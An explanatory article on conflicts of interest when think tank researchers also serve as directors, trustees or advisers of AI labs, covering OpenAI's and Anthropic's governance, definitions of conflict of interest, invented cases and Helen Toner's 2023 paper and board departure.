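# Conflicts of interest when AI safety researchers at think tanks also oversee or advise AI labs

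## AI labs, their boards, and the think tanks that study them

In AI policy, a lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models; OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. Think tank researchers study these companies, estimate what new models can do, brief officials on the dangers and draft rules that the labs would have to follow. Some of these researchers, and some of the people who run the think tanks, also serve a lab as directors, trustees or advisers. The lab gains expertise it may lack, and they learn things about the company that outsiders rarely can. But the two roles have different purposes, and money, loyalty or friendship from one can sway a person's judgment in the other. That risk is a conflict of interest, even if the person behaves impeccably.

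### Director, trustee, observer, adviser

How much a dual role of this kind matters depends a good deal on which role it is. Directors have the most power and the most legal responsibility. A company's board picks the chief executive and supervises the leadership, who hire and manage everyone else. In the default arrangement, as Anthropic explained when it announced its own governance structure in 2023, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and directors often take their pay in shares, so that they gain when the stockholders gain. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, also gives directors wide access to company records. They can learn about unreleased models, security failures and finances, and they have to keep most of it to themselves. Much of the close work happens in committees. Anthropic's board has one for safety and risk, whose members in October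 2026 were the chief executive of Novartis, Vas Narasimhan, and a former Trump White House official, Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

Pay in shares can be worth a great deal of money. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), so a 0.01% stake would be worth $96.5 million. But not every director holds shares. OpenAI's independent directors held no equity while a nonprofit board ran the whole organisation.

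A trustee, in Anthropic's arrangement, stands one step further back. Trustees do not run the company or vote on its products. They elect and remove directors, advise the leadership, and must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. They cannot sack the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; they would have to work through the directors they elect. Their terms last one year, and they hold no equity. (Holding no equity is not the same as working for nothing, since a company can pay a trustee a fee.)

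A board observer sits in on directors' meetings and reads most of the same papers but has no vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024. Observers do not owe the company a director's legal duties. A contract usually sets what they may see and what they must keep secret, and the board can ask them to leave, for instance while its lawyers give advice.

Advisers have no vote and no right to information. They see what the company chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and the company can ignore their advice. Some are unpaid, while others receive fees or shares. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, began advising Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar and no equity. Other advisory posts are close to ordinary jobs. In November 2026 OpenAI made Dan Driscoll,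 a former US Army secretary, its "senior counselor for national security modernization". CNA's *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* lists duties including advising the leadership, dealing with officials and academic institutions, and helping internal teams understand what security organisations need.

### Who controls the two labs

OpenAI has two boards, one for its nonprofit and one for its business. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, whose directors controlled the for-profit company created later. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined the nonprofit's board in 2021. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its ownership, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC while the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors may pursue stockholders' financial interests together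 with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains how this form works. After the reorganisation, the Foundation held roughly a quarter of the company's shares. More important for oversight, it can also appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors.

One board formally supervises the other, but most of the same people sit on both. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and the OpenAI Foundation appointed two financial executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, dates those appointments to July 2026 and connects them with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

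The Foundation's board and the company's board are most clearly separated on safety. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, oversees safety across the whole organisation and can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, is a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026 and has the same roles on the two boards, according to the Italian news report *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

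In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor wrote that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in programmes ranging from Alzheimer's research to "AI resilience". The resilience programme includes support for independent testing of AI models and basic research on their safety. The Foundation, which controls one of the largest labs, is therefore also becoming a funder of outside work on the risks of labs' products.

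Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of stock that lets them elect four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees" with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

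### The institutes

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in 2019 and works mainly on AI. Its staff publish data-heavy reports on subjects such as computer chips, Chinese AI research and the testing of models. When it announced Toner's appointment, OpenAI (2021) described CSET's work as nonpartisan analysis for the policy community. In practice, that community consists of congressional staff, officials in the security agencies and the journalists who cover them. Most of CSET's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

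The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is smaller and focuses more on the labs themselves. It grew out of a research group at Oxford and became independent in 2021. It publishes papers on how companies and governments should handle powerful models, including when to test them, what should stop a release and whether developers need a licence. Government officials and the labs' policy teams read these papers, and former GovAI fellows work in both government and the labs. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of GovAI too.

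RAND is far older and larger than either. It began as a research project for the US military at the end of the Second World War and still earns most of its income from contracts with federal agencies, which are also the first to read much of its work. AI is a fairly recent addition to its research, which ranges from nuclear strategy to health insurance, and philanthropic grants have paid for part of the AI work.

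The other three think tanks worked on foreign policy, defence or economics before they took up AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in 2007, writes mainly for the Pentagon, Congress and people who expect to serve in the next administration. Its donors include foundations, governments and companies, including defence contractors and technology firms. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studies international affairs, while the Brookings Institution covers almost every field of US public policy. Both are more than a century old. Unlike CSET and GovAI, they have their own endowments to fall back on, but they also raise money from outside donors.

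None of the six institutes belongs to a lab. Any link between an institute and a lab is through shared people, shared funders, contracts or grants. "Affiliated think tank" is a convenient name for an institute with such a link.

### Why the same people turn up in both places

Very few people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and those who did moved between a handful of employers. Toner advised policymakers and grant-makers on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later became chief executive of RAND. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. He became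 one of Anthropic's first trustees and then advised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. In 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a director of its Foundation.

The labs sought people with this background. OpenAI gave Toner's "deep expertise in AI policy" as a reason for choosing her. Anthropic reported that its board had searched for a year for the first trustees and wanted people who understood the risks and likely course of AI. In 2021 or 2023, a company that wanted an outsider with such knowledge had few places to look besides the institutes, the universities and the other labs.

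The same philanthropies also supported many of the labs and think tanks. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and also funded CSET, GovAI and some of RAND's work on AI. People still move between these organisations. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving as its head of life sciences, and put an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, in charge of the programme that will fund safety research.

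Policy work can also lead to a job at a lab. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, ran the Carnegie Endowment until July 2026. He co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California law that protects AI whistleblowers and requires high-revenue developers to report on their standards and on incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Cuéllar became a trustee of Anthropic in January 2026 and left the trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

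### Dual roles since 2017

The table lists people who came to a lab role from one of these institutes, from the institutes' main philanthropic funder, or from AI safety research.

| Person | Employer or main post | Lab role | Dates | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Director, OpenAI | 2017–2021 | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | RAND (adjunct, by 2023) | Director, OpenAI | 2018–November 2023 | Left after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and he returned |
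| Helen Toner | CSET | Director, OpenAI | September 2021–November 2023 | Left in the same episode |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Adviser, xAI | From 2023 | Still advising in 2025 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND | Trustee, Anthropic | 2023 | Stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | ARC | Trustee, Anthropic | 2023–April 2024 | Left for the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI |
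| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | Director, OpenAI; now on the Foundation's board only | From August 2024 | In post in September 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | CNAS | Trustee, Anthropic | From June 2025 | In post in October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment, until July 2026 | Trustee, Anthropic | January–August 2026 | Joined Anthropic's staff |
| Ben Bernanke | Brookings | Trustee, Anthropic | From July 2026 | In post in October 2026 |
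| Paul Christiano | Founder of ARC, formerly at CAISI | Director, OpenAI Foundation | From September 2026 | Newly in post |

Some people in the table had other ties that it does not list. Toner and McCauley, for instance, both sat on GovAI's advisory board while directors of OpenAI. The table omits several of Anthropic's first trustees because they ran health and development charities or, in one case, an organisation that supports effective altruism projects.

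The more recent trustees come from a wider range of fields than in 2023, when a trustee with a policy or research post was likely to come from the small world of AI safety. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Anthropic (2026) said he could help it anticipate how AI will affect workforces and economies. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined the trust in October 2026 and is its first physicist, according to Kahn. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

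Three of the trustees in the table, Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar, left within a year of Anthropic announcing their appointments. Each left because of another job. Matheny kept his existing job at RAND, Christiano joined the government, and Cuéllar went to work for Anthropic, whose directors he had been helping to choose as a trustee.

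## What counts as a conflict of interest

All the main definitions treat a conflict of interest as a risk, so Jason Matheny could sensibly leave Anthropic's trust over possible conflicts without ever having favoured the company. The definitions differ over what must create the risk, which matters most for people who serve a lab without pay.

### Thompson, the Institute of Medicine and Davis

Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, date the first court case to use "conflict of interest" in roughly its modern sense to 1949, and they doubt that any ordinary English dictionary had an entry for it before 1971. Much of the later work on defining the term comes from medicine, where doctors may take money from drug companies while treating patients and running trials.

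Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, offers an influential definition. It defines a conflict of interest as "a set of conditions" in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as the validity of research (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's role. There is usually nothing wrong with a secondary interest, such as earning a living or winning promotion, but it becomes objectionable when it outweighs the primary interest in a professional decision.

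In 2009, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, adopted a similar definition. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on professional judgment "or actions". The words "or actions" help cover a researcher who reaches the right answer but then withholds the report for six months. Thompson (2009) narrowed his own definition in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*. The circumstances must now be "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk", which excludes trivial risks, and the belief must rest on experience of similar cases.

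In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, the philosopher Michael Davis writes that a conflict of interest exists when someone who should exercise judgment on another's behalf has a special connection, commitment or other interest that makes him less likely to judge correctly. For example, a client who hires an engineer to design a bridge depends on the engineer's judgment because the client cannot check the design. A conflict of interest makes that judgment less reliable.

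Under Davis's account, it is unclear on whose behalf a think tank researcher exercises judgment. She has an employer, but the congressional staff who read her work also depend on it, and most of them cannot check it. This matters because Davis allows a client who understands a conflict to accept it. An employer can do so, but nobody asks the readers. The accounts from Thompson and the Institute do not require a client, only that the research has a purpose that something else could displace.

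Davis's account more easily covers people who overcorrect. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an academic engineer who has a proposal before a committee he has been asked to join. He may favour his own proposal without knowing it, or he may overcorrect and treat his rivals too kindly. Either way, his judgment has become less reliable. A researcher on a lab's board could likewise criticise the lab too harshly to prove her independence. The other two definitions cover her only if one first names a secondary interest, such as a wish to look independent.

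### Why a good judge can still have a conflict

The National Academies committee held that finding a conflict of interest is a judgment about the situation, not the professional in it. People accused of a conflict often reply that they would never let it affect them, but outsiders cannot see their motives. A policy report contains dozens of small choices about what to compare, what to leave out and how strongly to word a warning. Investigating the motive behind each would be intrusive and would probably settle nothing.

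Asking readers to judge the work instead does not help much either, because most lack the knowledge to do so, and those who have it may reach their verdict after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls with respectable reasons on each side, so whether people accept the result depends on whether they trust the person who made the decision. That person cannot confidently vouch for herself because, as Davis tells his engineer, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve."

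Martin and Gabard, contributors to a book that Davis co-edited, count an interest as a conflict if it would significantly threaten the duties of "a typical person" in the role, according to Metapsychology's review *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*. By this definition, an unusually upright director has the same conflict as an ordinary one, even though they may still judge well.

Law firms routinely check for conflicts before they accept a client, and as Davis and Johnston explain, the profession censures lawyers who take the work without dealing with a conflict, not lawyers who discover that they have one. The same distinction between having a conflict and doing something wrong applies at a think tank. A critic can show that a researcher has a conflict by establishing the tie and the work it bears on, but needs evidence about the report itself to show that she slanted it.

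### The severity test

Conflicts of interest vary in severity. Thompson and the Institute assess them with the same test, which has three questions about how likely undue influence is and three about how serious the resulting harm would be. The right-hand column below shows how these questions apply to someone who works at a think tank and also oversees or advises a lab.

| | Question | What makes the conflict worse |
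|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How valuable is the secondary interest? | Shares or fees that are large beside a researcher's salary |
| Likelihood | How long and close is the relationship? | A board seat held for years, compared with one paid talk |
| Likelihood | How much discretion does the person have? | Freedom to choose the topic, the evidence and the recommendation |
| Harm | How important is the primary interest? | Advice on dangerous models, or oversight of them |
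| Harm | How far would the consequences reach? | A law that covers every lab, or doubt about colleagues' work |
| Harm | How accountable is the person? | No independent reviewer who could catch a slanted conclusion |

The National Academies committee judged the size of a financial interest relative to typical income in the profession, though it warned that even small gifts can build a relationship and influence people without their noticing. It gave a continuing seat on a company board as an example of a long, close tie. The committee and Thompson both note that standard methods limit discretion and so leave less room for improper influence. Policy research has few standard methods, so two competent people can read the same evidence on model testing and recommend different laws.

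Accountability is hard to secure because peer review, in Thompson's view, checks the results of particular projects better than it checks the direction of research as a whole. A think tank affiliated with an AI lab could publish ten sound papers on Chinese AI and none on that lab, and no reviewer of any single paper would have reason to object.

The test is qualitative, and it allows for the benefits of involving someone who has a conflict. In Thompson's example, a scientist discovered a treatment and holds the patent on it, and letting that scientist help design the trial may be the only way to get valid results. Labs can make a similar argument for directors who understand AI safety. In medicine, the committee wanted such arrangements to be exceptional and to include safeguards that reduce the risk.

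### Bias, lack of time, clashing duties and shared opinions

Bias is a slant in a researcher's judgment. It can occur without any outside ties, and a researcher with a serious conflict of interest can still be fair. How often outside ties produce bias is an empirical question.

A conflict of commitment concerns time. If the head of an institute spends two days a week on a lab's business, the institute may suffer even if it publishes nothing about AI. However admirable the outside work is, the employer can object that it is not getting the work it pays for.

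The National Academies committee called it a conflict of obligation when a person has two duties, neither of them secondary, and cannot meet both. Its example was a doctor who must keep a contagious patient's secret and also protect someone whom that patient may infect. Lawyers count such clashes as conflicts of interest, as when one lawyer represents both the plaintiff and the defendant. The law professor Marc Rodwin thinks that Thompson and the Institute confused matters by departing from legal usage. Under the legal definition in Rodwin's *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, a person has a conflict of interest when they have an obligation to serve someone or perform a role, and either incentives or conflicting loyalties, such as loyalty to a second organisation, encourage them to breach it.

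A researcher who agrees with Anthropic's approach to safety but has no tie to the company has an opinion, not a conflict of interest. Rodwin objects to the idea of "intellectual conflicts" because it would turn every possible source of bias into a conflict of interest. He adds that most of its supporters want conflicts to be tolerated more, on the grounds that if opinions aren't regulated, financial interests needn't be either. *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab, 2019) instead defends a very broad definition that covers threats to good judgment. Rodwin's objection seems stronger for AI policy, because everyone competent in the field has views about the labs, and a concept that included them all would no longer distinguish the people who sit on the labs' boards.

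Non-financial interests such as friendship, prestige and the hope of promotion differ from opinions because they give a person something to lose when her judgment goes against the lab. The committee counted professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues as secondary interests. In its view, rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it is more corrupting. An opinion can also become an interest. Someone who joined a lab's board because she believed the lab was careful would find it embarrassing to publish the opposite.

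### "Actual", "potential" and "apparent"

Policies and news reports often use the phrase "potential conflict of interest", which the bioethicists Matthew McCoy and Ezekiel Emanuel reject in an article summarised in EASE's *B* (2017). They argue that a conflict exists as soon as a secondary interest has the potential to bias someone, so the phrase wrongly implies that the conflict begins only when bias or harm occurs. "Potential" is still accurate when a tie exists but the work it would affect has not begun, as when a lab trustee's institute may start studying that lab next year.

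The term "apparent" has caused more trouble. Thompson advises against telling professionals to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, and the Institute's committee largely agreed. Outsiders identify every conflict without seeing motives, so in that sense all conflicts are appearances. If a policy contrasts apparent conflicts with actual ones, readers may infer that an actual conflict requires proof of a corrupted decision. Such proof would establish misconduct, which calls for different procedures. Thompson also objects that a loose idea of appearance is unfair because it lets critics condemn proper conduct that looks suspicious to people who do not know the facts.

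According to ArtsJournal's *The Philosophy Of Conflict-Of-Interest Rules*, the editor Michael Kinsley holds that controversies over appearances are pointless because only an actual conflict matters. In the same piece, Thompson answers that the rules exist to avoid an inquiry into motives.

The case for taking appearances seriously rests on public trust. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, points out that conflicts can undermine trust in research even without evidence that its quality has suffered. If officials discount think tank work on AI because some of the researchers serve labs, they will discount the sound warnings too. McDonald addresses this concern in *Ethics and Conflict of Interest* with a definition that requires only an interest "sufficient to appear to influence" a person's duties. Thompson also wants to protect public confidence, but he asks what reasonable people would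 suspect if they knew the relevant public facts.

Davis offers the most usable compromise. He says an apparent conflict exists where someone could reasonably conclude from the available information that there is a conflict. It is merely apparent if the person can show that the interest is absent, or that there is no reason it would affect her judgment. Showing this resolves the apparent conflict, but to resolve an actual one she must give up the interest, withdraw, or get informed consent from those she serves. On this view, critics may raise an apparent conflict without proof of bad faith, but they need facts about the tie and must drop the charge if better facts refute it.

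If a journalist in 2022 had assumed that an independent director of OpenAI owned shares in the company, proof that the director owned none would have removed that suspicion. The director would still have held a board seat, which can itself create a conflict of interest.

### Whether an unpaid seat can create a conflict

Take a researcher who sits on a lab's board without pay or shares. The lab's charter commits it to developing AI for everyone's benefit. The argument that she has no conflict of interest runs like this:

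1. A conflict of interest needs a secondary interest that could displace the purpose of her research.
2. She earns nothing from the seat and owns nothing that gains value when the lab does well.
3. The lab's mission and her research serve the same public purpose.
4. If the two roles ever pull apart, she faces two duties with equal claims on her.
5. So she may have a conflict of obligation, but she has no conflict of interest.

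The opposing argument accepts that she gains no money:

1. Secondary interests include recognition, advancement and favours to colleagues.
2. The seat gives her status and colleagues, and a share of the credit or blame for what the lab does.
3. As a researcher, her job is to describe the lab accurately, including where it fails its mission. The lab's success is secondary to that.
4. An unwelcome finding could cost her the seat, the colleagues or the credit.
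5. So the seat creates a risk of undue influence on her research, and she has a conflict of interest.

The arguments conflict over the mission, and there the second is more convincing. A researcher often needs to ask whether a lab is living up to its charter, and she cannot assume the answer. Sharing the mission may even increase the pressure on her, since someone convinced that this lab is humanity's best hope could have a stronger motive than a shareholder to hold back a damaging report. Affiliation can also matter without a fee. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) reports that affiliation with interested partisans easily influences people's judgments. Rodwin's definition supports the same conclusion more directly, since it treats divided loyalty as sufficient.

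Davis's licensing case partly supports this. An engineering society offered to cover travel, lodging and meals for the members of a state licensing board, who were most likely unpaid volunteers. Davis put the value at no more than about $500 each and still found a real conflict, because the members might later view the society "with a friendlier eye than the facts justify". He also thought the conflict might be small enough to accept. The benefit was tangible, however, so the case does not show whether a seat that brings only status and companionship would also create a conflict.

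The first argument is right that undue influence is less likely without pay. It is also right that part of the director's difficulty is a clash of duties, such as between keeping the lab's secrets and warning her readers, which giving up a salary does not ease.

### Five invented cases

The person in each of these cases works at a think tank. The ratings are judgments, and any of them could change if a few details were different.

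| Case | Likelihood of undue influence | Harm | Conflict of interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unpaid director of a lab writes on lab regulation | Medium to high | High | Yes |
| A paid adviser to a lab writes on crop insurance | Very low | Low | Not in this work |
| A lab's trustee runs an institute that gets a fifth of its budget from the lab | High | High | Yes, in both roles |
| A junior researcher on model testing is married to a lab executive who holds shares | High | Medium | Yes |
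| A critic of a lab privately hopes that it will hire him | Low to medium, then high once they discuss a job | Medium | Depends on the definition |

The unpaid director has years of close contact with the lab and wide discretion over what to recommend. Her advice could end up in a law that binds all the lab's competitors. Thompson and the Institute would count her status and her colleagues as secondary interests, while Rodwin would point to her divided loyalty. Davis's definition also fits if the officials who rely on her report count as people she exercises judgment for.

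The crop insurance case shows why a tie to a lab is not enough to create a conflict of interest. The adviser's fee may be large, but the lab has nothing at stake in her report. The payment might still make a reader suspicious. Under Davis's test this would be only the appearance of a conflict, because she can show that the fee gives her no reason to change her conclusions. It would become an actual conflict if the report compared AI systems that predict harvests and the lab sold one. If the advisory work takes up too much of her time, her employer can also complain about a conflict of commitment.

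The trustee has a reason to go easy on a donor when he runs the institute, and a reason not to elect directors who might cut the grant when he serves on the lab's board. The National Academies committee worried less about money paid to an institution and subject to its controls than about money paid to an individual, but this individual has to balance the institution's budget. The grant may also cast doubt on colleagues who have never dealt with the lab.

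Lawyers who marry customarily tell their firm at once and report their spouse's employer and investments, according to Davis and Johnston. For the junior researcher, her household's wealth and the closeness of the relationship make undue influence likely. The potential harm is only medium because she does not choose the team's methods alone and outside reviewers check the results. It would be high if she ran the institute.

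The critic who hopes for a job at the lab is the hardest to classify. The Institute lists the desire for professional advancement as a secondary interest, and on Davis's account the critic's judgment may be unreliable in either direction, since he could soften his criticism to please the lab or sharpen it to get noticed. But Thompson would limit charges of conflict to circumstances that rules specify and that reasonable people can assess from public facts, and they can't assess a private hope that way. The field also has few employers, so a rule that treated every hope of a job as a conflict would apply to a large share of its researchers. A job application, or talks about a post, would be a more workable threshold.

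## A director's loyalty against a researcher's freedom to publish

An unpaid director who also writes about AI policy probably has a conflict of interest from the day she joins a lab's board. It becomes a practical problem when she wants to publish something the lab would rather she didn't. Helen Toner faced this problem in October 2023, two years after she joined OpenAI's board, when she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. A month later, she and three other directors fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board.

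### What a nonprofit's directors owe under Delaware law

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with no stockholders, and its directors owe it much the same duties as the directors of a business. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, by reading the papers, asking questions and taking enough time. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a decision that turned out badly, and they require gross negligence to find a breach.

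The duty of loyalty is stricter. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must not use their position for private gain or injure the corporation. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the same court held that knowingly failing to supervise the corporation is also disloyal. So a director who notices warning signs at a lab and ignores them can breach her duty of loyalty even if she gains nothing by it.

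In a business, the stockholders' interests largely determine what a director's loyalty should serve, but a charity has no stockholders. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the court held that people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. The state attorney general normally enforces that duty, since there are no investors to sue. The goals and the assets usually don't conflict, but in OpenAI's case it matters a great deal which takes priority when they do.

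A director's duty of confidentiality follows from her duty of loyalty. She has access to a lab's secrets because she needs them to govern, and she may not use them for anything else, including a research paper. The obligation continues after she leaves the board. Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report wrongdoing to the authorities, so they would do little to protect a director who published what she knew in a think tank report.

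### What a policy researcher owes readers

No comparable body of law covers a researcher's duties to her readers. They come from her employer's standards and from readers' reasonable assumptions that the facts are true, that she has not left out anything that would change the conclusion, and that she has mentioned any tie to the organisations she writes about. CSET holds itself to standards of this kind. Dewey Murdick, then its director, told Axios (2023) that the centre gives policymakers "unbiased, nonpartisan" information and starts its research without an ideology. Toner later described its independence in similar terms, telling 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that CSET's job was to "tell it like it is".

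A director can be sued for breaching her duties, whereas a researcher who fails her readers may lose her reputation or her job, but her readers cannot sue her. Someone who holds both roles therefore has a strong incentive to put her duties as a director first when the two conflict, and her readers may never find out.

The table gives some situations in which a person with both roles would struggle to satisfy both.

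| Situation | Her duty as a director | Her duty as a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that an unreleased model failed a safety test | Keep it secret | Avoid giving readers a picture of the lab that she knows is wrong |
| A rival lab handles a risk better | Avoid needless harm to her own lab | Report the comparison accurately |
| A rival's employee tells her something in confidence | Share what her fellow directors need to know | Protect the source |
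| A colleague's draft contains an error that only secret information would reveal | Stay silent | Correct it |
| The paper concerns how well the lab's board works | Keep the board's discussions private | Describe what happens there |

A researcher who sits on a lab's board can often compare two labs from public facts, in measured language, without betraying anyone. Writing about her own lab's testing is much harder if she knows of a failed test that isn't public. If she praises the testing without mentioning the failure, she misleads her readers, and if she criticises it more harshly than the public facts justify, an attentive reader may guess why. Her only safe course is to avoid the subject, but then the institute loses the person who probably understands that lab best, and it can't fully explain why she isn't writing about it.

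### Toner's seat and "Decoding Intentions"

OpenAI knew that Toner was a working researcher when it appointed her to its board. Its announcement in September 2021 identified her as director of strategy at CSET and cited a paper she had co-written there as one of her qualifications. OpenAI noted that she had used the paper to call for new ways to test AI models and for sharing information about AI accidents. Altman praised her "emphasis on safety". The seat was unpaid and part-time, and she kept her job at CSET throughout.

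In October 2023 Toner published CSET's *Decoding Intentions* with two colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. They started from a familiar problem, which is that promises are cheap. A company that plans to cut corners will promise to be careful just as readily as one that means it. They therefore looked at costly signals: statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. Drawing on earlier scholarship, they set out four mechanisms:

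- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a pledge to test its models.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender accepts the expense from the start, for example by building test facilities.
- **Installment costs:** the sender commits itself to paying later, as with continuing inspections of its data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays up front but can earn the money back over time, as with investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

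Most of the paper is about governments. One of its three case studies covers military AI, and another covers governments' efforts to build democratic values into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the third, which is about how companies develop and release large language models.

There Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examined the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how it had been tested. They thought that researchers had received the card well but that it had worked less well as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. It had been overshadowed by the release of ChatGPT four months earlier, which created a sense of urgency at other companies. Google set up a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. The result, they wrote, seemed strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They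 also listed complaints about copyright, the working conditions of people who labelled data, and how easily users could get round the models' safety controls.

"Decoding Intentions" judged Anthropic more favourably. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable, and the paper took this as a sign that the company would not join in the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off elsewhere. The paper counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and concluded that the company wanted to encourage good norms in the industry rather than win back the money later through a larger market share. That was a generous reading of a competitor's motives, and few readers could have checked it. Murdick was more guarded in the Axios interview, saying that corporate signalling had gone well in some examples and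 that in others "we're not sure".

The passage on OpenAI is also generous in places. The three researchers explained that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous research preview, built on a model its customers were already using. This was "presumably" why the company had not done, or had not published, such detailed safety tests. The word is odd because one of the three was an OpenAI director, who might have been expected to know the reason.

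The paper's author note appears to have identified Toner as an unpaid member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, and her appointment had been public for two years. Readers can learn from such a note that a tie exists, but not whether she wrote the passage on OpenAI or had to leave out things she knew about the company.

### Altman's complaint and the firing

The New York Times reported that Altman complained in an email about the paper's criticism of OpenAI and its praise for Anthropic. According to *Who is Helen Toner the Australian woman ousted from the board*, Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of the challenges in developing AI, and Altman replied in effect that it was still criticism from a board member and was damaging the company. The Times also reported that Altman thought it was dangerous for a director to criticize the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating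 OpenAI's use of data.

The two sides disagree about what Altman did next. Toner said on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*, in May 2024 that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley, a fellow director, later supported part of this account, testifying that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Both women had voted to fire Altman before they gave these accounts. Altman testified in May 2026 at the same trial, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, adding that he felt badly about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider. His denial was general and does not settle what he told anyone about McCauley.

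On 17 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, removed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them but gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days the board agreed to take him back. Toner's term formally ended on 29 November, according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections.

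The sworn evidence points to causes other than the paper for Altman's firing and Toner's loss of her seat. In a video deposition shown at the trial, Toner gave several reasons for the vote: a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor", his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of the board's processes, and concerns that two of his senior managers had raised. The paper does not appear in her answer as reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and that she said no single action had led to the firing.

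Toner has an obvious interest in this version. If the board fired a chief executive because he had told her off, she would look petty and the other directors would look foolish. But Sutskever has less reason to protect her, since he switched sides within days and publicly regretted his part in the firing. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, which means they began in late 2022, long before the paper came out. He also collected some seventy pages of Slack messages to make his case to the other directors, according to a New Yorker investigation that thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #16*.

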